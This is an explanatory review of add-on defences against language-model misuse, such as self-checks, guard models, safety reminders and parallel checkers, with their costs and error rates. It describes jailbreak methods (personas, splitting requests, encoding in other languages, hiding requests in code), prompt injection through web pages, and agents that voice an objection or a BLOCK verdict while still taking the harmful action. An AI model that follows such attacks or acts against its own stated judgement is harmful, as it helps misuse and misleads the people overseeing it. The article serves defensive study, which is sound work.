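# Self-checks and other add-on defences against misuse of language models: how they work, what they cost and when they help

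## What an add-on defence is and how its success is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public train it to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and it usually does. An add-on defence is a safeguard that an operator places around the trained model to catch the harmful requests it fails to refuse. A second program, or a second call to the same model, checks the request or the answer, and a rule determines what the user receives based on the result. The defence doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine its responses.

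*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes add-on defences as external mechanisms that monitor, steer and constrain a model without expensive retraining. Much of their appeal is that an operator can add, tune or remove a check without changing the model, even when someone else owns it. The alternative is to keep training the model until it refuses the requests it should. An add-on should therefore be judged by how much protection it provides, how much expense and delay it adds, how many users it wrongly blocks, and how it compares with further training on these measures. A 2025 proposal recommended the simplest kind of add-on, in which the model checks itself, as an interim fix.

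### How a model learns to refuse, and where refusal fails

A model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, so it can write about nearly anything, including harmful subjects. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the kinds they rate highly, including refusals of harmful requests. Most developers also use adversarial training. They construct attacks that make the model misbehave, then train it to refuse them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, found that almost all leading models are trained this way. It also found that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so each round fixes only the kinds of attack that somebody has already found.

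A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would normally refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who takes a request P that the model refuses and submits a modified prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the response is on topic for P. They proposed two reasons why this works. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for refusing, and a prompt can make these aims conflict so that the model complies. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to process a request in an unusual format but never have learned to refuse anything in that format. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts that Wei and colleagues tried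 against the leading models of early 2023.

Refusal has improved since then, though unevenly. In the summer of 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four providers' flagship models with 1,500 jailbreaks, assembled mostly from publicly known techniques. They looked for jailbreaks that worked on more than 75% of the prompts in a whole area of misuse, such as chemical weapons or hacking, and found none for two providers' models and hundreds for the other two providers' models. These results describe whole systems, because providers of hosted models usually add defences beyond safety training, and a test from outside cannot distinguish what those defences stopped from what the model refused.

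Refusal can also fail without an attack. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests from three public test sets to Gemma-4-31B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, and sampled eight answers to each. The model complied at least once for 60 of the requests, about 9%.

### The parts of an add-on defence

Engineers call the code and prompts around a model its scaffold. The scaffold decides what text reaches the model and what happens to the output, and an add-on defence is a part of it. A request passes through in this order:

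1. The request arrives, together with any earlier conversation.
2. A checker may read the request. A checker is any model or classifier that judges whether a text is harmful.
3. The main model writes an answer, or refuses of its own accord.
4. A checker may read the answer, alone or alongside the request.
5. A rule turns the checker's verdict into an action.

A system can check the request, the answer or both. Some systems also monitor the model's internal computations, or the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. When a check raises a flag, the system can withhold the answer and show a refusal. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists other options, such as logging the event, removing or modifying the harmful part, or calling in a human. The rule for responding to a flag matters as much as the checker, because the user still gets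 the harmful answer if a flag triggers no action.

In a self-check, the model that answers the user is also the checker. The scaffold calls the model at least twice, once for the answer and once with a classifier prompt, which is a short instruction to output only the label "harmful" or "benign".

People often confuse three kinds of intervention. The lightest is a prompt added to an unchanged model, which requires no training. It may be a classifier prompt, which turns a general-purpose model into a checker, or a standing instruction that reminds the answering model to refuse. The second is a guard model, a separate and usually small model trained specifically to label requests or answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a stack of seven safeguards that included both a fixed prompt that primes the answering model to refuse and a guard model with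 8 billion weights. The third is a training-time defence, in which a developer changes the weights of the answering model. It is the only one of the three that is not an add-on.

The word "fine-tuning" causes much of the confusion. Karne fine-tuned a guard model, Qwen3Guard, on reworded harmful requests. This improved the add-on but did not change Gemma, the model that wrote the answers. Published groupings can also cause confusion. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a comparison of eleven defences, puts LlamaGuard and Self-Exam in one family because both inspect the output before its release. The grouping is useful for working out where the delay falls, but it hides the fact that LlamaGuard takes a trained guard model to build, whereas Self-Exam only takes prompting a language model to examine the answer.

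### The measures

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful items that a checker flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. Many checkers give each item a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Karne therefore set each checker's threshold so that the checker flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from real chat logs, and then measured its detection rate.

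Researchers often report a single figure instead, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Because AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, it doesn't show how well the defence works at the one threshold an operator has to choose.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user. It measures the whole system, and a checker's detection rate alone does not determine it. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100, the attack success rate is 10% with no checker. A checker that flags 95% of the 1,000 requests misses 50. If the model refuses all 50 of those anyway, the attack success rate falls to 0%. If it answers all 50, half of the harmful answers still reach users, and the rate is 5%. An add-on is meant to prevent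 what Karne calls a "leak", which is a request that the checker misses and the model answers.

Attack success rates are often hard to compare between systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the harmful requests used, what the attacker may do and what counts as success. Two rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each study measured its own accurately. Their analogy is a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, which any medical reader would reject.

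Reported attack success rates often differ because attackers were allowed different numbers of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Success rates also depend on the attack used. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search for jailbreaks against Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, and found that their guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%. With the same guard in place, the success rate was 19% for a different attack, in which another model kept rewriting its own prompts, even though that attack had a thirtieth of the search budget.

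The measured success rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer was harmful. Timm and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. With those error rates, a system that let 1% of attacks through would show a measured rate of about 3%, and roughly three quarters of the measured successes would be the judge's mistakes. Timm and colleagues require a jailbreak to work on more than 75% of prompts, so errors of this size don't decide their results, but they could account for most of the successes in a study that reports a rate of 2% or 3%.

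The other two measures are latency, the time a check adds before the user sees an answer, and cost, usually given in dollars per thousand calls. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured both, along with detection and false positives, for checkers from 17 developers. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a small guard model, flagged 94.9% of harmful requests in the test, took 0.19 seconds per request and cost about 13 cents per thousand requests when handling them one at a time. Processing them in batches on the same kind of hardware cut the cost to less than half a cent per thousand, so a quoted price depends on how the operator runs the checker as well as on the checker itself.

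### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful requests are rare, most of a checker's flags can be wrong even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a checker with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate reads 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It catches 950 of the harmful requests but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign ones, so about 9% of its flags are right. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the false flags drop to 999 and about half of all flags are right.

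The share of flags that are right is called precision. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detecting fraudulent websites, where the same problem arises, gives the general formula:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R \cdot r}{R \cdot r + F\,(1 - r)}$$

Here $R$ is the detection rate, $F$ the false-positive rate and $r$ the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful. With detection held at 95%, the formula gives:

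| Harmful requests | Flags that are right, at 1% false positives | Flags that are right, at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely improves precision. If the checker in the example caught all 1,000 of them, still with 1% false positives, 9.1% of its flags would be correct instead of 8.7%. When harmful requests are rare, nearly all the room for improvement is in the false-positive rate. How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. Ten false flags for each real one are unmanageable if a person has to review them all, but tolerable if a flag only sends the request to a slower, more careful checker.

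The effect also appears in measured systems. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for attacks on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. One detector with an AUROC of 0.879 still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the traffic. When they made up 1 in 1,000, its estimated precision was 0.4%, or one real attack in 250 alerts. Several of the detectors also flagged deliberately difficult harmless cases more often than ordinary ones, so a test set of easy harmless cases would have made them look more accurate.

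The size of the benign test set matters for the same reason. Waibl and colleagues recorded a false-positive rate of 0.0% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B on requests, but their set held 300 benign prompts, all chosen to be unambiguous. A checker with a true false-positive rate of 0.1% would make no errors on 300 such prompts about three times in four, and one with a true rate of 1% would make none about one time in twenty. In the example of a million requests, those rates would produce 999 and 9,990 false flags. Telling the two rates apart reliably takes thousands of benign prompts that resemble what users send.

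## Why models answer requests that they can recognise as harmful

The proposal that a model should check itself comes from Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They noticed that some models answer requests that they label harmful when asked separately. They called this a lack of metacognitive coherence, meaning that a model's behaviour conflicts with its own evaluation. The term also covers a model refusing a request that it labels benign. They suggested using the model's own label to catch misuse, as an interim solution until general-purpose models can detect misuse reliably without help.

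### The 2025 experiment

The experiment gives the model the same prompt in two separate calls. In one, the model receives it with a classifier prompt and outputs 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. In the other, the model receives it as an ordinary request, and the researchers check whether it answers. A mismatch is a prompt that the model labels harmful but answers.

Mariaccia and colleagues ran their models in January and February 2025, and added Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released just before this part of the study. Their dataset held 990 plain prompts, split equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. They don't say which of these prompts they used in the comparison.

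According to the abstract, Claude 3.7 answered prompts that it had correctly labelled harmful up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large did so more than 50% of the time. The results section instead reports that even the most capable models, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4, were incoherent on 30–50% of prompts. These figures may count different things, since the abstract describes only prompts that a model labelled harmful but answered, while the caption of the results chart also includes prompts that it labelled benign but refused. A check that blocks flagged requests can prevent answers to prompts labelled harmful, but it can't fix refusals of prompts labelled benign.

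Mariaccia and colleagues inferred from these figures that "simple scaffolding" could make models much more robust, especially Mistral's and Grok, which had the largest mismatch. They did not report testing such a system, so there is no comparison of attack success rates with and without the check. Their list of frequently asked questions mentions the cost of a "voting scaffold", but the paper never describes or tests one. The inference is sound up to a point, because code that blocks every request labelled 1 will stop the answers to those requests, but how much harm that prevents depends on what the answers contained.

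### Harmless answers to harmful requests

One borderline prompt in the dataset asks why people from Louisiana are so fat. A model could reasonably label this harmful because it insults a group, and then reply with public-health statistics. The comparison would count this as a mismatch, even though the reply contained nothing dangerous.

Models answer recognisably harmful requests often enough to matter. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 42,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Of its 6,000 prompts, 53% were labelled malicious, but only 509 drew a harmful response from any model. An automated judge labelled whole exchanges, and two human reviewers agreed with its labels on 93% and 95% of an audited sample. The prompt labels matched the judge's labels only 63% of the time, mostly because models gave safe responses to prompts labelled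 malicious.

Results also depend on how a study decides whether a model has answered. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a standard list. An audit checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, and found harmful help in only 13. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals in unusual words. A stricter procedure can give the opposite result. Karne used a judge model to decide whether Gemma had complied, and examined 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded softly. For 297 of these requests, two graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

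A mismatch rate of 30% or 50% therefore doesn't directly measure how much harm a self-check would prevent. Mariaccia and colleagues don't explain how they decided whether a model had answered, so their figures could be close to the rate of harmful answers or well above it.

### Why labelling is easier than refusing

Labelling a request is a narrower task than answering it. A classifier prompt presents the request as material to assess, and the model answers one question about it with one of two outputs. The model follows the instruction by judging the harm correctly. When a user sends the request directly, following the instruction means giving the help, which conflicts with avoiding harm. Wei and colleagues called this conflict competing objectives.

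A model can also have a higher threshold for refusing a request than for labelling it harmful, because developers try to limit over-refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) found a pattern of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests and two rewordings of each, then sent the same text in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted wrongly about 7% of the time, and in 60 of its 63 errors it predicted a refusal and then answered. Its error rate was 20.7% on requests that Gondil had classed as likely harmful, against 9.0% on borderline ones, which it almost always answered. Gondil's explanation is that the model recognises the likely harmful requests as such, but its real threshold for refusing is higher than the one it predicts. GPT-5.2 did not show this pattern. It answered after predicting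 a refusal 45 times and refused after predicting an answer 55 times.

How strongly helpfulness competes with safety seems to depend on the subject and phrasing of the request. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) asked five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) for help with harmful projects in seven domains. They gave substantive harmful guidance in 14.7% of responses about human trafficking and 85.7% about designing surveillance systems. The models complied more often when a request looked like an engineering or optimisation problem. Bugaud lists five possible explanations but did not test them. One is that this framing strengthens the models' tendency to follow instructions.

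### Separate signals inside the model

The separation also shows up in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading each token (a word or part of a word). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for it by comparing the activations that harmful and harmless instructions produce. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

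$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation at a chosen layer and token. The resulting direction depends on the token. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the instruction is harmful, which gives a harmfulness direction. A few tokens later, after the fixed formatting that precedes the reply, they group by whether the model is about to refuse, which gives a refusal direction.

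Researchers can add such a direction to a model's activations, which is called steering, and see what changes. Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each instruction asking whether it could cause harm. According to their online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is more persuasive, because "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal phrase, so the harmfulness direction must do more than make the model refuse. The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless instruction and a word that models use to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, and a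 self-check should catch these.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found that largely different sets of weights support producing, refusing, detecting and explaining harmful content. They identified the weights that contribute most to harmful answers and least to ordinary tasks, then set them to zero. Removing about 0.001% of the weights or less sharply reduced harmful output under jailbreaks, yet the models could still detect harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. But the altered models tended to refuse even the detection questions, so the researchers had to write the start of the reply for them to show that the ability was intact.

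*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model that can detect harm about equally well in several languages and still refuse unevenly across them. The harm signal appears in the middle layers and is shared across languages. The change that produces a refusal grows in the late layers and is nearly perpendicular to the harm signal, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer (0 would mean no alignment and 1 complete alignment).

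Some jailbreaks suppress the harm signal. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three attacks. Assigning the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal intact. Rewriting the request to sound acceptable suppressed the harm signal instead, and hiding the request in computer code suppressed both. A model asked to label the request would therefore have a good internal signal to draw on only under the persona attack. Under the other two attacks, signs of harm reappeared once the model was writing its answer, which was too late to stop the answer.

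### A separate signal is not always a better one

These findings suggest that a model's judgement of harm may be more reliable than its refusals. Mishra and colleagues tested this idea on 15 open-weight models.

The first test of whether recognising harm is separate from refusing used prompts that one model refused and another answered. A harm score that depends only on the prompt can't follow both models' decisions on such prompts, and a statistic built from the two comparisons comes out at zero. If each model's score follows its own decisions, the statistic is positive. It was 0.04 for activations at the end of the instruction, 0.23 for activations just before the reply, and 0.45 for a direct readout of the model's probability of refusing. The signal at the end of the instruction is therefore mostly independent of the decision to refuse.

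The earlier signal was also less useful. Mishra and colleagues tested models on harmful prompts reworded to look harmless and harmless prompts reworded to look harmful. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and about 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then tested Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, a monitor that reads the earlier signal, and set it to flag as many harmless prompts as each model refused. It caught 23% of the harmful prompts, did worse than refusal in 13 of the 15 models and clearly beat it in none. The later signal caught 44%, but it follows the model's own decision, and part of its advantage came from refusals missed by the phrase list used to detect them.

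Karne found that Gemma's harm signal was much weaker on the requests it answered than on those it refused, which may explain why the independent signal works less well than hoped. Neither study tested the kind of self-check that Mariaccia and colleagues proposed, in which the model gives a label in words and can use more of its computation than a single readout captures. Still, the separation of harmfulness and refusal inside a model is not evidence that its labels will identify the harmful requests it fails to refuse.

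### When the model acts as well as writes

AI agents show the same gap between judging and doing. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open-weight models workplace scenarios in which a policy prohibited one of the available actions. One version of each scenario asked for a verdict of ALLOW or BLOCK, and the other asked for the next action. In some cases a model answered BLOCK but still preferred the prohibited action.

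A simple classifier could still read information about safety from the activations while the model was choosing an action, but that information had little influence on the choice. Steering that reliably pushed the verdict towards BLOCK changed the model's preference between actions by only 1.0–3.6% as much as steering derived from the actions themselves. Chen and colleagues concluded that better recognition or self-critique may not be enough unless something connects the judgement to the action.

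In an add-on defence, the scaffold's rule connects the judgement that a request is harmful to the decision to block it. If the code blocks every request labelled harmful, the label takes effect however weakly the model's judgement influences its behaviour. A prompt that merely tells the model to consider the risks before it answers does not guarantee this. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on agent tasks and found that those that mentioned a risk in their reasoning tended to act more safely, but did not always do so.

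For agents, the rule has to apply to actions as well as text. *Lumen-bench* (2026) includes 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive tool call in a test of harmful requests. In 8.6% of them, the model refused or objected in words while carrying out the harmful action. The share was about half for Llama-4-Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1.

### The most a self-check can gain

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 35 of 100 harmful requests, and labels 27 of those 35 requests harmful when asked. A scaffold that always acts on the label stops 27 answers and lets 8 through. In general, if $a$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully and $g$ is the share of those that it labels harmful, then

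$$\text{attack success rate with the self-check} = a\,(1 - g)$$

In the example $a$ is 0.35 and $g$ is 27/35, or about 0.77, which gives 0.08.

A second model might recognise harm equally well but already refuse everything it labels harmful. It would answer only the 8 harmful requests that it mistakes for benign, and a self-check would stop none of them. If the first model also labels as harmful all 65 requests that it refuses, both models detect 92% of the harmful requests, but the self-check helps only the first, where it prevents 27 harmful answers. This benefit comes entirely from metacognitive incoherence, so it shrinks as developers train models to act on what they recognise.

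This ceiling applies to only one label. A better classifier prompt might catch some of the remaining 8. Showing the model its finished answer might also help, because Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm can reappear during writing.

The rule also blocks benign requests that the model wrongly labels harmful but would otherwise have answered. Mariaccia and colleagues expected Mistral's models to gain more than most, but Mistral Large labelled 10.6% of the benign prompts harmful. A self-check would have blocked all of these, though the model may already have been refusing some of them.

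### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 0-or-1 comparison on models released in 2026, so the published figures describe models that are nearly two years old. The nearest substitute is Bugaud's study, which used 140 scenarios, each in two versions. One version asked the model to identify and analyse a harm, and the other asked for help committing it. Bugaud counted how often a model did well at the first and also gave substantive help with the second.

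The five open-weight models recognised the harm but still helped in 4% of cases about trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. Comparing these figures with the overall compliance rates gives a rough estimate of how many harmful answers a self-check could prevent. Compliance was 85.7% for surveillance, and the models recognised the harm in nearly every case where they helped. For trafficking, compliance was 14.7%, and they recognised the harm in perhaps a quarter of those cases. These estimates are probably optimistic, because the first version of each scenario stated that there was a harm to find, which a classifier prompt does not.

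Bugaud also tested five proprietary models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Most complied so rarely that even a perfect self-check could lower their rates only slightly on requests like these. Average compliance was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A self-check could make more difference for GPT-5.2, which had an average of 9.0% and a rate of 40.4% on scientific fraud, though the second figure is based on few scenarios. Copilot may add its own instructions and filters, so the models alone might comply more often.

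All of Bugaud's requests were direct. Self-checks could improve safety much more when users try to jailbreak a model, given the jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found against two providers' flagship models. But a self-check would stop those attacks only if the models label the jailbreak prompts harmful, which does not appear to have been tested in any published work.

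## Checking the request before the model answers

A check on the request can stop a harmful answer before the model writes any of it. The cheapest approach is to add an instruction to refuse harmful requests and rely on the model to follow it. This produces no separate verdict, so an operator who wants one that code can enforce has to make a second call, either before the main model starts or while it is writing.

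### A reminder or policy in the system prompt

The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message in every conversation. A safety reminder usually goes there, though some versions come right after the user's request. The model reads the reminder and the request together and writes one reply. It gives no separate verdict for the scaffold to act on, so a jailbreak that outweighs the reminder still succeeds.

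xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt with a short policy on what to refuse and a warning about jailbreaks. The company found that the policy greatly reduced harmful answers. Its published rates, apparently measured with the prompt in place, are at most 1% for harmful requests, with or without a jailbreak, and 14% for harmful agent tasks. The card gives no rates without the prompt, so the size of the improvement is unknown. A year later, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still listed system prompts as one layer, alongside safety training and, in some products, filters on incoming requests.

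*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several reminders on eight models. It uses jailbreaks that had already worked and benign requests that the models had refused, so both error rates start very high.

| Text added after the request | Jailbreaks that succeed | Previously refused benign requests still refused | Ordinary benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
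| Reminder to be helpful | 68.2% | 60.0% | 0.0% |
| Reminder to be safe | 30.5% | 85.2% | 2.9% |
| Both | 45.7% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| Chosen for each request | 35.2% | 55.7% | 0.1% |

The reminder to be helpful cut jailbreak success by 28 percentage points, although it gives the model no reason to refuse. The choice of test items probably explains much of this. A jailbreak selected because it worked on one exact prompt may fail after almost any change to that prompt. A cautious estimate of the safety reminder's effect is therefore 38 points, its margin over the helpfulness reminder, rather than the full 66. The last row of the table shows Weng and colleagues' method, which uses the model's activations to choose a reminder suited to the request. It made fewer errors overall than any fixed reminder, but only operators with access to the activations can use it.

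A safety reminder can make a model refuse more harmless prompts, even if it still answers nearly all ordinary test questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested Self-Reminder, a safety reminder published in 2023, on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. With the reminder, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, refusals rose from 12.2% to 20.6%.

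### A classifier prompt before the answer

NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA, includes a ready-made self-check on requests. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check*, a page of its documentation, sets out the procedure:

1. The scaffold copies the user's message into a template, which asks whether the instruction would make a language model break moderation policies.
2. A model answers yes or no. By default this is the main model, but the operator can assign another.
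3. If the answer is yes, the scaffold returns a fixed refusal and never asks the main model for a reply. If it is no, the request goes ahead.

The check adds a model call and a delay for every user. It also works only as well as the model follows the template, and NVIDIA recommends a guard model when the model doesn't follow it reliably.

The wording of the template matters too. NVIDIA's short version leaves the model to decide what moderation policies forbid. The longer version, which is slower but more robust, lists strict rules for the model to apply. One rule blocks any message that contains code or asks the model to execute code, so a programming assistant that used the template unchanged would reject many ordinary requests. Another blocks requests to impersonate someone, which would also block harmless role play. NVIDIA offers these templates only as starting points and tells operators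 to evaluate and customise them.

A checker that is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can fail in a different way. The scaffold limits how many tokens the checker may write, with a default of 1,024. If the reasoning uses them all, the checker stops before it reaches yes or no and returns nothing visible. The scaffold treats this empty output as unsafe and blocks the request. NVIDIA advises setting a limit that covers both the reasoning and the verdict, and gives 2,048 as an example. Blocking is safer than letting the request through, but the false alarms probably fall most often on borderline requests, which take the longest to reason through.

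An operator can also run several checks on each request, such as one for harmful content and one for relevance to the topic. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* explains how to run these checks simultaneously to save time. It warns against doing this when a check alters the request, because the result may then depend on which check finishes first.

### A check that runs alongside the answer

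A parallel check removes most of the wait by starting the checker and the main model together. *LLMs Can Defend Themselves Against Jailbreaking in a Practical Manner* (2024), a short paper, proposed a defence of this kind called SelfDefend and described it as general enough for all existing jailbreaks. Its evidence came from manual trials on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A few months later, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the defence systematically in *SelfDefend*.

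SelfDefend sends each request to two copies of a model. One writes an answer, which the scaffold holds back while the other checks the request using a detection prompt. The second copy outputs "No" if it finds no problem, or quotes the harmful part if it finds one. The scaffold releases the answer if the output is "No". Otherwise, it discards the answer and sends a refusal that names the harmful part.

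Wang and colleagues wrote two detection prompts. The direct prompt asks which part of the text might violate safety policies. The intent prompt has the model summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary. These are the average attack success rates across ten kinds of jailbreak:

| Model | No check | Direct prompt | Intent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 59.8% | 23.6% |
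| GPT-4 | 31.5% | 5.0% | 9.4% |

The direct prompt barely helped GPT-3.5, which seldom recognised the jailbreaks when asked about them. GPT-4 recognised most of them without having to summarise the intent first, but the few it missed could be the same prompts that it answered. In one attack, where another model keeps rewriting the prompt, GPT-4 answered 33 of 100 prompts. The direct check missed 11, including 10 that GPT-4 answered.

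For most of the attacks, Wang and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the success rates may include harmless replies. With the direct prompt, the share of 805 everyday prompts that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.3% to 94.6%. They considered the effect on normal users negligible, but the same drop would mean about 27,000 more refusals per million benign requests. With the intent prompt, the share fell by only 0.3 points.

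In three of the four configurations, more than 95% of normal prompts took no extra time. The checker usually needs to write only one word, so it finishes long before the answer does. Wang and colleagues measured delay as the total time with the defence minus the time the main model takes alone. By that measure, a check adds no delay if it ends before the answer is complete, even if the user has had to wait for the first words to appear.

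Running a check in parallel with the model is riskier for agents, since a scaffold can hold back text but can't always undo an action. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs checks in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a check flags the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends making the agent wait for the check when starting the agent would be too costly or risky.

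### The overhead of different methods

Some request-side defences need far more computation than a single self-check. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the request and runs a safety check on many shortened versions. SmoothLLM makes several randomly altered copies of the request, has the model answer them all, and combines the results. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) compares both with a new method that is closer to a reminder tailored to each request. A small trained model selects which words of the request to keep, to remove a jailbreak's padding and leave its purpose. The scaffold puts those words in the system prompt as a statement of what the user wants, and the main model still receives the full original request.

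| Method | Extra tokens per request | Added delay, one call at a time | Added delay, calls batched | Jailbreaks that succeed | Benign questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | none | none | 35% | not measured |
| Erase-and-check | about 9,000 | 4,200 ms | 880 ms | 4% | 3.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 4,260 | 2,000 ms | 500 ms | 7% | 4.1% |
| SecurityLingua | 32 | 25 ms | not given | 1% | 0% |

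The 32 tokens are about 11% of the average request length in the test, so the average request is roughly 290 tokens long. A self-check that rereads the request inside a 100-token template would therefore use about 400 tokens, far fewer than Erase-and-check or SmoothLLM. A reasoning model that generates another 1,000 tokens to reach its verdict would more than triple that total.

SmoothLLM also lowered GPT-4's average score on four knowledge and reasoning tests from 69.7 to 58.0, because the model was answering altered copies of the questions.

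The delays are more reliable than the success rates. Li and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and early 2024 against four fixed types of attack. In half of the twelve combinations, fewer than 5% of attacks worked even with no defence. The averages therefore depend heavily on one attack, an automated random search, which is the only one that often got past SmoothLLM. An attacker who knew about SecurityLingua might also get round it by implying the harmful purpose without stating it, since the small model can only pick out words already in the request.

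### What the request does not reveal

A check based only on the request is a prediction of what the model will write. The same request can lead to a refusal, a safe general answer or usable instructions, but the check's result is the same for all three. In the study of 6,000 prompts described earlier, a perfect detector of malicious prompts would have blocked about six times as many prompts as led to harm. Missing a harmful answer is more dangerous than blocking a harmless one, and it can happen when the request looks acceptable but the answer supplies the harmful part. Only a check on the answer can catch that.

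An agent receives much of the text that needs checking after the user's request. For example, a user may ask for a summary of a web page in which somebody else has hidden instructions to the model. A check on the user's message can't detect this attack, which is known as prompt injection. Checks may also cover less of the system than an operator expects. In OpenAI's toolkit, request checks run only for the first agent in a chain, so the company advises putting further checks next to the tools that act on the world.

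Encoded or indirect wording makes the prediction harder because the checker must first work out what the request means. If the main model interprets such wording better than the checker does, it can answer a harmful request that the checker passed. To make a cheaper checker, Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on GPT-4's classifications of English prompts. The version trained with the direct prompt missed more than 70% of harmful requests in Bengali, while GPT-4 missed 14% with the same prompt.

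Indirect wording hides a request's purpose even when the language is familiar. One attack in the SelfDefend tests splits a request into parts that each look innocent. When the attack targeted GPT-3.5, the small checker missed 78% of the prompts with direct detection and 18% with the intent version. Asking for the purpose of the whole request therefore improves detection, though the intent version still missed 58% of the Bengali prompts.

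### Enmo Safety and models that already refuse well

Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, combined several request-side methods in a wrapper of about 200 lines of code. For each request, the wrapper does the following:

1. It searches the text for phrases linked to jailbreaks, prompt injection and ten categories of harm, and calculates a risk score.
2. It adds a general safety prompt, plus specific guidance for any category that matched.
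3. It puts outside documents between tags and tells the model to treat them as data, not as instructions. This technique is called spotlighting.
4. If the risk score is high and the reply looks like a set of instructions, it replaces the reply with a refusal.

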